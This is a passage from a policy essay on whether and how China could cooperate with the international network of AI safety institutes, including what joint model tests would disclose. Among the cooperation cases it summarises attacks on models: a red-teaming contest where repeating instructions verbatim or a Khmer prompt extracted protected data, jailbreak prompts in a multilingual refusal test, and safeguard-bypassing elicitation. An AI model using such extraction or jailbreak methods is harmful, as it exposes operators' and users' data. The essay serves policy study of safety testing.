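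Some Chinese security experts would not separate the passage on human control from the rest, though an American evaluator might regard only that passage as being about safety and the rest as a complaint about trade. Concordia AI describes a December 2024 essay, from a think tank with close ties to China's security authorities, that listed developing AI more slowly than other countries as a risk to national security, alongside cyberattacks and deepfakes. On that view, American chip controls threaten *anquan*, and a meeting on AI safety is a natural place to object to them.

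The American government has shown no interest in the kind of global framework Beijing wants. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit that Xi chaired in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". That opposition need not rule out joint work on testing, because the Network's guidance is voluntary.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented it as a response to developing countries that wanted help closing the digital divide. The agreement signed in 2026 commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

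WAICO operates outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing (Caixin Global, 2026). When a reporter asked how WAICO would relate to the UN's own work on AI, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian answered that China was committed to governing AI under the UN framework, but he described no formal link between WAICO and the UN's work (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026).

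WAICO grew from 29 founding members in July to 38 by November 2026, when China became the first country to ratify the agreement establishing it. The foreign ministry said it would now work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month (*Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, Vesti.ru).

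The foreign ministry wants members to coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. WAICO could compete with the Network on standards, though for now the competition is mostly theoretical. The programmes Xi announced alongside WAICO's launch were 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and an AI-powered weather warning system for 30 countries. None of them involves testing frontier models for catastrophic risks.

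### The fear of containment

Before the official talks with the United States in 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that AI safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Catherine Thorbecke, who reported the warning in The Korea Times, explained that Chinese officials had seen Washington use "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls, and feared it would use "AI safety" the same way.

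Posts from such an account are not government policy, and may be meant to test an argument or prepare the Chinese public for talks that fail. But the concern fits Xi's objection to overstretching national security, and the United States has given Chinese officials some grounds for it by blacklisting BAAI and ordering CAISI to assess adversaries' AI systems. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the United States would use the results of a joint test to justify new export controls.

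This fear would affect some kinds of cooperation more than others. A Chinese institute could compare scoring methods without revealing anything Washington might use against a Chinese company. It would have much more reason to hesitate before telling American officials that a particular Chinese model could help with a cyberattack, which is the kind of finding they would most want to hear.

### Whether Beijing wants to join the Network

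In Paris, someone asked Fu why China had no AI safety institute. She replied that CnAISDA was equivalent to one, that China had followed the development of the foreign institutes, and that it wanted to take part in international dialogue. The question gave her an obvious chance to ask for membership in the network, but her centre's account includes no such request. This is only weak evidence that China did not want to join, because a public request would have risked a public refusal.

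The government's later choices are better evidence. It put its effort into the United Nations and an organisation that it had proposed and would host in Shanghai. Thorbecke argues that Beijing sees writing the rules as a source of geopolitical power. If so, the Network has become less attractive over time. Its ten members have already designed several joint exercises and published guidance, so if China joined, it would begin by learning methods that other governments had chosen.

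On the other hand, China did not need CnAISDA to work through the United Nations, its usual forum, and Singer and colleagues see its creation as a sign that China is willing to discuss advanced AI elsewhere. Some in China are also interested in the kind of work the Network does. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to China's internet regulator. The report proposed cross-border warning systems, supported by shared evaluation tools and testing platforms, and emergency procedures that could include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of a model.

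China would probably be more interested in a joint project it helped design than in membership on the existing terms. A joint project would also suit the Network's more cautious members, because they could try one exercise with China before deciding whether to admit it.

### A seat at the table or fear of catastrophe

Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. That view fits the priority that China's leaders have given to economic growth. For example, the final version of the country's 2023 rules on generative AI was less restrictive than the draft. CnAISDA suits that priority because it gives China a voice abroad without imposing anything on Chinese developers.

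China's leadership also appears to take the risks seriously. In April 2025, the Politburo held only its second study session on AI, which included a call for monitoring, warning and emergency response. Two months earlier, a session on public security had placed AI risks alongside natural disasters, unsafe food and cyberattacks. In the same week as that earlier session, the government published a revised national emergency plan that listed AI safety among the risks officials should monitor.

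These documents carry more weight than speeches at Davos or Paris because they are written mainly for Chinese officials rather than to win goodwill abroad. Their language has also persisted, from the Politburo session through Xi's speech of July 2026 to the guidelines of that October. But they rarely specify which dangers the leaders have in mind, and a system to monitor AI risks could cover fraud or political rumours as easily as loss of human control.

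Both accounts could be right, because a government can worry about dangerous AI and still see CnAISDA mainly as a way into foreign meetings. Beijing's actions fit this, since the new safety requirements for Chinese companies come from the internet regulator, not CnAISDA. Foreign institutes would therefore learn more about how seriously Beijing takes these risks from what the regulator demands of Chinese developers than from what CnAISDA's experts tell them.

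## Cooperation short of membership

Chinese and Western evaluators already work together in several ways that did not require China to join the Network. Some researchers think such contact is worthwhile even if China never joins. Elmgren and Guest gave an example in 2024, before China had named a counterpart institute. If the British or American institute wanted to discuss how to measure whether a model helps a beginner make a biological weapon, people from CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory could give a fairly authoritative account of Chinese practice. On narrow topics like this, a foreign institute would get many of the benefits of dealing with an official counterpart.

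### Three tiers of membership

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published the most detailed plan for limited cooperation shortly before the San Francisco meeting in November 2024. In it, Adan and colleagues proposed dividing the Network's members into three tiers, a structure that the World Trade Organization and many other international bodies use.

| Tier | Who would qualify | Part in decisions | Access |
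|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or an equivalent | Full vote | All shared resources, and the right to lead working groups |
| Associate | Countries whose governments have only begun to work on AI safety | Can observe and join some discussions, but has no vote | Working groups and some shared resources |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies and perhaps individuals | None | Particular projects or working groups, and some resources |

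China's work on AI safety is too advanced to fit the basic description of an associate. But Adan and colleagues thought the tier could also suit a country with a substantial programme that core members hesitated to work with closely because of weak cybersecurity or geopolitics. As an associate, China could discuss subjects of common interest with the core members, who would not have to discuss other subjects with it.

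Their other option was to admit particular people and institutions as observers, but not the Chinese government. They named Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and two other prominent experts, as well as Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. They noted that CAICT, as part of a ministry, had stronger links to the government than the rest.

The reason for starting with individuals, university centres and technical laboratories is mainly political. The United States and its allies might refuse to work with the Chinese government as a whole, but a professor can explain a test without committing Beijing to anything. Scientists may also be more interested in the Network's subject than officials are. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first in the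 more than 1,500 written submissions that organisers collected before one of the international AI meetings of summer 2026. Most other groups put safety first.

This approach does less for security. If no Chinese institution can refuse the state's demands, sharing a secret with a university is hardly safer than sharing it with a ministry. Members would still have to decide what to show an observer.

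The Network does not appear to have adopted the tiers. An arrangement similar to the observer tier has developed outside the Network, largely through meetings that Singapore organises.

### What each form of contact reveals

The tiers settle who takes part, but the risk depends more on what the participants do together. The main forms of contact, from the least disclosure to the most, are:

1. Experts attend meetings, where they need reveal only what they choose to say.
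2. Experts write a scientific report together, and share their judgement of evidence that is mostly public.
3. Each side publishes some of its methods, and the other adopts whatever it finds useful.
4. A group works on one project for a fixed time, and its members see each other's unfinished work.
5. Institutes run the same public test separately and compare results, which shows how good each of them is at testing.
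6. Institutes test a model together, which can expose the model's weaknesses and the evaluators' techniques.

The forms of cooperation are ordered by what each requires, but an expert speaking freely at a conference dinner could still disclose more than a careful one in a joint test.

### Meetings

The best-known unofficial meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements about AI's dangers. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the series in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Yao signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was closely involved in the early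 meetings, according to IAPS.

The dialogues continued with a fourth in Shanghai in 2025 and a fifth in London in April 2026. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the London statement in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They also wanted a legal agreement to back this up, because they did not think voluntary promises were enough.

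The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, but they recommended that each leading country develop "domestic capacity" to evaluate models and did not propose a joint testing body. The official Chinese translation describes this capacity as *zizhu* (自主), a word that also suggests self-reliance.

No government appears to have adopted the proposed legal agreement. At the London meeting, however, prominent Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a detailed text about cyberattacks and biological weapons, subjects their governments find difficult to discuss.

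Britain has gone furthest among the Network's members in approaching China directly. UK AISI met the new Beijing institute in October 2024, shortly before or after the foreign secretary, David Lammy, visited Beijing. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier* (Singer, 2024) urged him to raise AI safety as one of the few areas where the two countries could cooperate.

China and the UK held their first formal dialogue on AI in 2025 and agreed to continue exchanges and "practical cooperation", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025). They held another in Beijing on 20 May 2026. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry arms control official and a British Foreign Office director chaired it, and that the two sides agreed to deepen their cooperation.

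British contact with China has lasted, but it is unclear what evaluators have gained from it. Neither UK AISI nor the Beijing institute seems to have published any result of their 2024 meeting, and talks led by diplomats are a poor substitute for comparing tests.

### Reports written together

The governments that met at Bletchley commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Chinese experts have worked on it from the start. Singer and colleagues report that Zeng Yi sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, Zhang was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it.

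Yao, Zhang and Zeng also worked on the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which lists them as authors along with Ng. According to the report, more than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The experts had full control over the content.

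Chinese and British scientists helped write the report, so officials in Beijing and London could not easily dismiss its account of the evidence as the other side's propaganda. That could save time in a negotiation. But reviewing the evidence does not require anyone to show how they test a model.

In May 2026 Singapore held its second international scientific exchange on AI safety, a year after the first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published that July, set out the resulting research priorities. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua, as well as the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office. All contributed in a personal capacity.

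Nobody from CAISI is on the list, although several American developers sent people. Employees of both Anthropic and Alibaba contributed, even though in the weeks between the meeting and the report Anthropic publicly accused Alibaba of misusing its models.

The priorities include better tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and studies of how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Casper and Mindermann also want evaluators to test open-weight models before release for the worst that someone could do by retraining them. This recommendation is notable because the report has contributors from CAICT, Alibaba and Huawei, and Fu Ying has defended open models. The contributors spoke only for themselves, so the report does not commit their organisations to such testing.

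### Methods that each side adopts alone

Institutes can share test methods by publishing them, without meeting the people who use them. The clearest case is Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of Inspect, UK AISI's software. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought the laboratory's work had moved closer to British and American evaluations in both the risks covered and the methods used.

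Adan and colleagues think institutes can safely share a good deal in this way, including which models they think need testing, what to test them for, and the testing software. They expect institutes to be more careful with a model's internal design and with techniques for eliciting its abilities, because a rival could use these to build more powerful systems.

The institute gives up little by publishing its software, but it may learn nothing in return. Shanghai AI Laboratory published its results, so British evaluators could at least see what it had found with the software. They would not see the results of a Chinese body that used it privately.

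### Projects with an end date

Adan and colleagues suggest that the Network try working with Chinese research institutions in temporary groups, each of which might design one test or collect good practices for reducing one risk. If the members could not work together, the problems would end with the project, and they would know not to repeat the arrangement.

The Network is not known to have set up such a group with Chinese members, but the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has run similar projects with Chinese participants for years. More than 100 Chinese experts belong to the AI committee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, Europe's standards representative in China. They chair two of the committee's five working groups. By December 2025 they had led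 work on six published standards, including one on keeping automated AI systems controllable, and were leading five more.

One of the unfinished documents is guidance on risks from generative AI. Experts from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud were helping to write it when they proposed a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They intended to borrow the ISO framework but said its technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. The changes would be too large for the Chinese standard to count as an adoption of the international one. Many Chinese experts at the meeting welcomed the proposal, and some wanted to publish before ISO did.

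Joint drafting can therefore give two countries the same categories and vocabulary without giving them the same test. The shared terms still help an evaluator understand a Chinese result, but they are less useful to a company that hopes to pass one test and sell its model everywhere.

### Testing together

There seems to be no public case of a Chinese institution and a Network member agreeing to run the same test separately and compare their results. Both sides have what they need for this, including public tests and open-weight models that each could run on its own computers.

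Singapore has brought people from several countries together to red-team the same systems, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. Singer and colleagues mention that Singapore has worked on red-teaming with BAAI. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also runs a regional red-teaming challenge. In the first, in late 2024, participants from nine Asian countries tested language models for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages.

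In the 2026 challenge, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries, including China, tried to extract protected data from simulated AI applications (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026). Simple tricks often worked, such as asking an application to repeat its instructions word for word. The same prompt could fail once and succeed the next time. One application revealed its data at the first simple question in Khmer, but attempts in English failed for more than an hour. IMDA planned to publish the full results later in the year.

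Japan's institute was a partner, and the French and South Korean institutes sent observers. The Chinese partner was Concordia AI. BAAI was not a partner, perhaps because the United States had put it on the Entity List, though Singapore does not appear to have given a reason.

The exercise shows that Network members are willing to join a shared test with a Chinese organisation when little is at stake. The applications were simulations containing secrets invented for the contest, and Concordia AI is not a government evaluator. No Chinese institution is known to have joined a Network member in testing a frontier model for catastrophic risks, the form of cooperation that would require the most disclosure.

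### The case for letting ideas travel

Singer and colleagues think foreigners who want to influence Chinese AI safety should spend less effort on formal structures, because a country is more likely to keep a safety practice it adopted for its own reasons. A government that tests models because it fears an accident at home still has that reason after a quarrel with Washington, but it may drop a promise to a joint institution.

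They also suggest that China's leaders may worry more about a dangerous Chinese model than about a foreign one, because the country's internet controls keep most foreign models away from ordinary users. A foreign evaluator could therefore have more influence by showing China how to find dangers in its own models than by asking it to sign an agreement.

The main example of China adapting international safety efforts at home is the set of safety commitments that Chinese companies made through CAICT's industry alliance. By mid-2025, seventeen companies had signed these commitments, while only three Chinese companies (Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax) had signed the international version agreed in Seoul. CnAISDA is another example, since some of its founders became interested in creating a Chinese institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs at Bletchley.

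These cases show that ideas about AI safety can spread to China without a treaty or membership in the Network, but they are weaker evidence that such ideas last. DeepSeek, for example, did not sign again when CnAISDA reissued the Chinese commitments. The Network has kept the same ten members through a change of American president. Two years is too short to tell which approach is more durable.

Ideas also change when other countries adopt them. The Chinese commitments put less emphasis on risk thresholds than the Seoul ones, and Alibaba Cloud's experts planned to rewrite the ISO specifications. A government that adopts a practice for its own reasons will keep the parts that suit it, and for catastrophic risks these may not be the parts that matter most to other countries.

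This approach also cannot replace international meetings altogether. The Chinese companies had a text to adapt because governments and developers had negotiated one in Seoul. The argument is a better reason for not waiting for China to join the Network than for giving up on shared institutions.

### Whether such contact is too thin to matter

Sceptics can fairly say that most of this cooperation has produced only documents. The scientists at the International Dialogues cannot bind their governments, and the contributors to the Singapore report did not speak for their employers. There is no well-documented case of a Chinese developer delaying or changing a model because of these contacts.

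Supporters sometimes respond by citing the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the International Dialogues to these conferences, which it credits with contributing to several arms control treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

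The precedent shows that unofficial contact can matter, but it may work too slowly for the scientists in London, who were worried about the next twelve months. The first Pugwash conference met in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and governments still had to negotiate the treaty themselves.

Sharing methods has worked faster. Less than two years after the Bletchley summit, a Chinese state-backed laboratory was using the British institute's software to test for many of the same dangers the institute tests for. The tests gave Chinese companies and regulators results they could act on, though testing alone did not make any Chinese model safer.

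The objection also depends on membership offering much more than limited contact does. The Network's own joint work is voluntary and has used public models, so if limited contact is not enough to change what Chinese developers do, membership might not be either.

### Whether it leads to full access

Opponents of cooperation can object that limited cooperation leads to closer cooperation. Once CAICT has observed a few projects, refusing it a larger role could look like an insult. Evaluators who have worked together for years may also tell each other more than their governments intended.

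Experience so far gives little support to the first fear. Chinese scientists have met Western ones in the International Dialogues since 2023, and UK AISI has been in contact with Chinese organisations since at least 2024. No Chinese evaluator is known to have received an unreleased Western model as a result. Even full members of the Network do not get such access through membership, so an observer in a project on scoring methods would not get it either.

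The objection applies more strongly to the tiers themselves. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that some countries may be disappointed with their formal status. If China became an associate, it could reasonably ask why Kenya had a vote when China, with several institutions that test advanced models, did not. Temporary projects avoid this problem because they end without anyone having to deny China a higher status.

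The risk that evaluators will reveal too much is harder to remove, and it grows as the work becomes more technical. Institutes could reduce it by agreeing beforehand on what their staff may present, as they presumably already do for other sensitive subjects, but this would prevent some of the most useful conversations.

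## What a joint test would reveal to its participants

Most of what institutes exchange in a joint test is of little use to a rival state or someone trying to build a weapon, and much of it is already public. The main exceptions are the questions in a weapons test, the methods that bring out a model's full ability, and the model itself if it is unreleased. The strength of the security objection to testing with China therefore depends on what the institutes test and how.

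### What changes hands

Institutes that run a test together may exchange eight kinds of material.

| Material | What a recipient could do with it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Risk definition | Learn which dangers worry the other side | Low, unless it describes a specific weakness |
| Task set | Repeat the test, train a model to pass it, or learn from dangerous questions | None if public, high for weapons and serious cyberattacks |
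| Scoring rules | Grade answers in the same way | Low, unless the marking guide contains dangerous answers |
| Software | Run tests more cheaply and consistently | Low |
| Elicitation methods | Get better performance from a model, in a test or anywhere else | Low for general advice, high for a dangerous task |
| Model access | Look for weaknesses, or copy abilities by training another model on the answers | None for an open-weight model, very high for an unreleased one |
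| Raw transcripts | Read the tasks, the prompts and the model's answers | As high as the most dangerous thing in them |
| Results | Learn which models are strongest and where safeguards fail | High before a model's release, usually lower afterwards |

Risk definitions are usually harmless to share because institutes and developers already publish the dangers they test for. They become sensitive when they get specific. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of estimating the risk that AI-assisted hacking poses to a country's digital infrastructure. This may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which no government would want to give a rival.

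A task set can help a developer even if the questions contain no secrets. Someone who wants to build a model with a dangerous ability needs a way to measure progress, and a good test provides one.

Testing software carries a different risk, since a partner could hide a backdoor in a program that several institutes write together. For tools that check claims about AI systems, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. The same precautions would suit testing software, and the main British and Singaporean programs are already open-source.

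Two institutes that agreed to keep their elicitation methods private could inadvertently reveal them by exchanging transcripts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs, which contain the elicitation prompt along with the task and the answer.

Results reveal less, but Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that leaked results could still lead a competitor or a malicious group to research they would not otherwise have thought promising.

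### Why elicitation is the hard case

To learn how dangerous a model could be in skilled hands, an evaluator has to make it perform as well as possible. The methods for doing this also work outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and so helped evaluators avoid underestimating models. Some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

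Suppose an open-weight model correctly answers 20% of a set of difficult laboratory questions with no help, and 60% after an evaluator gives it better instructions, a search tool and some extra training. The evaluator should report 60%, because a determined user could reach that level too. But anyone who has the evaluator's method can raise their own copy of the model to 60%.

A rival state and a weapon maker would benefit differently. Chinese AI companies employ many engineers whose job is to get more out of models, so general tricks would save them little time. A small group trying to make a weapon may have no such engineers, and one good recipe for a model it can download might be all it needs. That group would not be at the meeting, so the danger comes from leaks. Each additional institute that holds the recipe, Chinese or not, makes a leak more likely.

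General advice on elicitation is already public. In its July 2026 guidance, the network suggests rewording instructions that a model misunderstands, trying different levels of reasoning effort, and accounting for how many attempts the model gets. Three narrower kinds of information remain sensitive: methods for a particular dangerous task, ways around a particular model's safeguards, and training that removes those safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues also think that sharing elicitation methods would contribute little to overall AI progress compared with developers' direct efforts to improve their models.

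Keeping these methods secret also creates a risk. A Chinese institute with weaker methods could test an open-weight model, get a low score and report in good faith that the model was safe. People around the world might download it before anyone discovered the mistake.

A foreign institute could reduce this danger by telling the Chinese evaluators that it had got a much higher score from the same model, without explaining how. The evaluators would then know to keep trying. The warning would have to stay confidential, because a weapon maker who saw it would also learn that the ability was there to find.

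### A test of refusals in ten languages

The exercise on whether models refuse harmful requests in different languages is a useful example because the Network's members published almost everything about it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

The risk definition covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards). The members published a short description of an acceptable answer for each category. The task set was about 700 English prompts from three existing collections, which the members translated, fully or in part, into nine other languages. They put the prompts on a public website.

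A judging model and then human reviewers decided whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Singapore's institute wrote a guide for reviewers in the other countries and used Moonshot, Singapore's open-source software, to run the tests.

The exercise needed little elicitation because it measured safeguards rather than the models' full ability. Singapore's institute tested some settings beforehand, such as the maximum answer length. The 251 jailbreaking prompts were the closest thing to a secret elicitation method, but the members had adapted them from Meta's public collection.

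Both models were open-weight, so the members did not need special access. The transcripts were probably the most sensitive material. In Mandarin, Cantonese and three other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning but then supplied some harmful instructions. However, anyone could have got similar answers by running the public prompts on the same models.

The members also published the results, without saying which model got which scores. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, generally within about 10–15% of the English results, and weakest against jailbreaking. An attacker could conclude that another language was worth trying, but Vij and colleagues note that this pattern was already common knowledge.

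A Chinese institute that took part would have learned very little beyond what it can now read. It would have heard the members discuss how to classify difficult answers, but those discussions have no obvious military value. The members might have gained more than they gave away. Most languages had few reviewers, and Australia ran an independent check of the Mandarin test. A Chinese partner could have supplied more native speakers and pointed out translated prompts that made little sense in China. Bucknall and colleagues single out multilingual testing as an area where global cooperation could be especially useful.

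### A test for help with biological weapons

The same eight items look very different if two institutes test whether an unreleased model would help someone make a biological weapon.

Even the risk definition needs care, because a useful one identifies where untrained people are likely to fail. The tasks deal with those difficulties and the marking guide contains the correct answers, so together they could serve as a textbook. Only the software is harmless, because a program that sends questions to a model and records the answers works the same way whatever the subject.

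To elicit the model's capabilities, the evaluators would try to get past its safeguards or ask the developer for a version without them. Others could learn from their notes how to bypass the safeguards. Anyone given access to the model would gain an ability that nobody outside the developer had, possibly in its least protected form. The transcripts could be more dangerous than the test questions, since they would contain the best help the model could give. A weapon maker could learn from even a one-word result whether the model was worth stealing.

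Few institutes could run such a test properly. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the American and British institutes test their models before release. Natasha Crampton, who leads responsible AI at Microsoft, said that testing for national security risks required expertise "uniquely held" by such institutes and the agencies they work with, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

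Close allies are careful with this material too. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods, but for "sensitive reporting" they planned to use the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Washington's short-lived request to withhold new models from Britain also came from a wish to review them first.

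Britain and the United States would therefore not need a special rule to keep China out of a biological weapons test. Most members of the Network would presumably not take part either.

### Public models and dangerous subjects

These examples differ in how dangerous the subject is and how available the model is, and either factor alone can make a test sensitive.

Testing an unreleased model for refusals in Mandarin would involve harmless questions, but it would give Chinese evaluators early access to a commercial product. A developer would have little reason to agree, since the evaluators could run the same test after release.

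Testing an open-weight model for help with biological weapons is the more important case for China, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. Providing the model reveals nothing new, but the questions and elicitation methods are as dangerous as before. Each institute could instead use its own secret questions and methods and tell the other only its broad conclusion, such as whether the model would give a beginner substantial help.

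This arrangement also has a scientific advantage. Thurnherr warns that institutes that share too much could end up with a "monoculture", all using the same methods and missing the same problems. Two institutes that reach the same conclusion by different methods provide better evidence than two that run the same test.

If the two sides get different results, however, neither can see why. One may have asked easier questions, or the other may have found a better way to bring out the model's knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure environments that let people run a test while keeping its data private. Such an environment could eventually help, though both governments would first have to trust it.

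### Which areas rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical AI safety in which rivals might cooperate: protocols, verification, evaluations and infrastructure. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Verification means technical ways to confirm a claim, for example about how much computing power a developer used. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software.

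For each area, they asked whether cooperation could advance dangerous AI abilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

| Area | Advances AI abilities in general | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other sensitive information | Creates an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
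| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They concluded that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure, but did not advise against cooperating on the other two. They rated no risk higher than moderate. They rated evaluations slightly safer to share than infrastructure, because someone could use shared computers to build a harmful system.

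The single rating for evaluations covers both tests for biased answers and tests for help with weapons, so it doesn't describe either accurately. Bucknall and colleagues recognise this in their discussion, where they recommend that rivals concentrate on less sensitive subjects. They also regard writing a test together as much safer than running a joint exercise that gives a rival access to the model and the evaluators' systems.

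The ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, none of whom lists a Chinese affiliation. Some, including Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer, have argued for or taken part in dialogue with China. A security official might well rate the risks higher. The study considered only risks, so the ranking does not show where cooperation would do the most good. Protocols are safe mainly because they record what everyone already knows, which may limit what either side learns from them.

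Thurnherr reached similar conclusions about what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the Network. The framework sorts information by whether it belongs to a company and whether a leak could advance AI abilities or threaten national security. Testing standards, software and definitions of incidents can readily be shared. Results shared after a model's release and detailed testing methods fall into a "gray area" that requires a decision in each case. Thurnherr would not share unreleased models or pre-release test results with the Network as a whole, although close allies might still exchange them.

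The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Thurnherr also co-wrote the Bucknall study, and Adan and colleagues adapted their list of low-risk information from Thurnherr's work. But Thurnherr's proposal was for institutes that already cooperate. Material too sensitive for them is certainly too sensitive for China, and it could still be withheld if China had a seat.

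### What evaluators should keep back

The Canadian institute's advice on selective disclosure can help evaluators decide which parts of a test they can publish and which they should withhold. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the institute recommends that evaluators report a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest.

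Besides dangerous material and ways to defeat a model's safeguards, they should hold back a large share of the ordinary test questions, so that developers cannot train their models on them.

Evaluators can withhold a dangerous question set and instead describe how they created and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. Outsiders can still judge a good deal from this. Suppose one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87. If the evaluators also publish the range of scores they would expect on similar questions, in this case 74% to 89% for the first model, a foreign institute can tell without seeing any questions that the second model may not be better. But the institute could not repeat the test, and it would have to take the evaluators' word for the scores.

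Testers withhold ordinary questions mainly because a developer in any country could spoil a test by training on them, which has little to do with national security. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its own models, so giving it a private question set is riskier than giving one to CAICT, even if both are equally close to the state.

The advice also treats the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer as separate audiences. The institute says trusted bodies, such as members of the Network, might receive details of successful jailbreaks. If China joined and the other members followed this advice literally, a Chinese institute could qualify for material that the public does not get. Members would need to decide what to share with each recipient instead of treating membership as proof of trust. Britain and Canada already distinguish between recipients when they keep sensitive reports within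 the Five Eyes.

### What the security objection rules out

Opponents of cooperation expect everything a Chinese institute learns to reach the Chinese state. If they are right, it would be wrong to run any joint test of an unreleased model, because access alone gives away too much. It would also be wrong to share the questions, marking guides, elicitation methods or transcripts from tests on weapons and serious cyberattacks, even if the model is public.

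The objection does not apply to tests that put public questions to public models, since the Chinese state can already obtain both. These include most refusal tests and some tests of agents. For example, the South Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether agents could complete 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer service, without leaking data. Singapore AISI reported that an agent could complete its task and still mishandle the data. A similar test with China would reveal little of military value.

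Public tests of hacking ability are harder to judge. Korea AISI lists Cybench, a public collection of hacking tasks, among the tests in the Network's second joint exercise. Although the tasks are public, an evaluator who explained an unusually high score would be teaching the others how to make a model better at hacking. The institutes could avoid this by all agreeing to use the same basic method, or by sharing their scores but not their methods.

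For dangerous subjects, the participants could also test the same open-weight model separately and in secret, then share only their conclusions. The security objection does not entirely rule this out, but a conclusion about a dangerous ability can also be sensitive, so governments would have to decide case by case.

The objection is therefore strongest against tests that bear most directly on catastrophic risk. A joint test of refusals might not show whether a Chinese model helps with biological weapons. But it could make Chinese evaluators better at finding out for themselves, because every kind of test requires clear tasks, reliable grading and an honest estimate of uncertainty.

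The US government might refuse even the harmless tests for political reasons. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among CAISI's aims in the Network. An American official could object on those grounds to working with a Chinese government body, even if the test revealed nothing sensitive.

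## How well Chinese institutions can test for catastrophic risks

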